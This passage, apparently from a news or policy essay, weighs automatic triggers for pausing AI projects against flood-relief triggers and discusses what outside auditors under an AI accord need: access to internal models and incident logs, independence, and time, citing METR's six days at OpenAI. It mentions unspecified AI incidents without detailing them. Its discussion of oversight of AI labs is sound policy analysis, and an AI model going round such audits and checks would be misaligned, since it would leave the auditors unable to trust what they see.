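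Other lessons do not apply well to AI. A flood plan can release cash automatically because a mistaken payment still helps poor families, whereas a mistaken order to halt an AI project could cost billions. An automatic trigger is therefore easier to defend for a first step, such as an independent inspection or a delay of a few weeks, than for a long pause. Better accuracy scores for forecasters would also help less with AI than with a quiet country at risk of war, because the dispute over AI catastrophe is about events for which nobody can yet score forecasts.

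The accord's auditors will be an early test of outside measurement. Their value will depend on whether they can see internal models and incident logs, who can dismiss them, whether they may publish what they find, and how long they have. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who doubts that self-policing is enough, said the consequences of such incidents will grow as the models improve.
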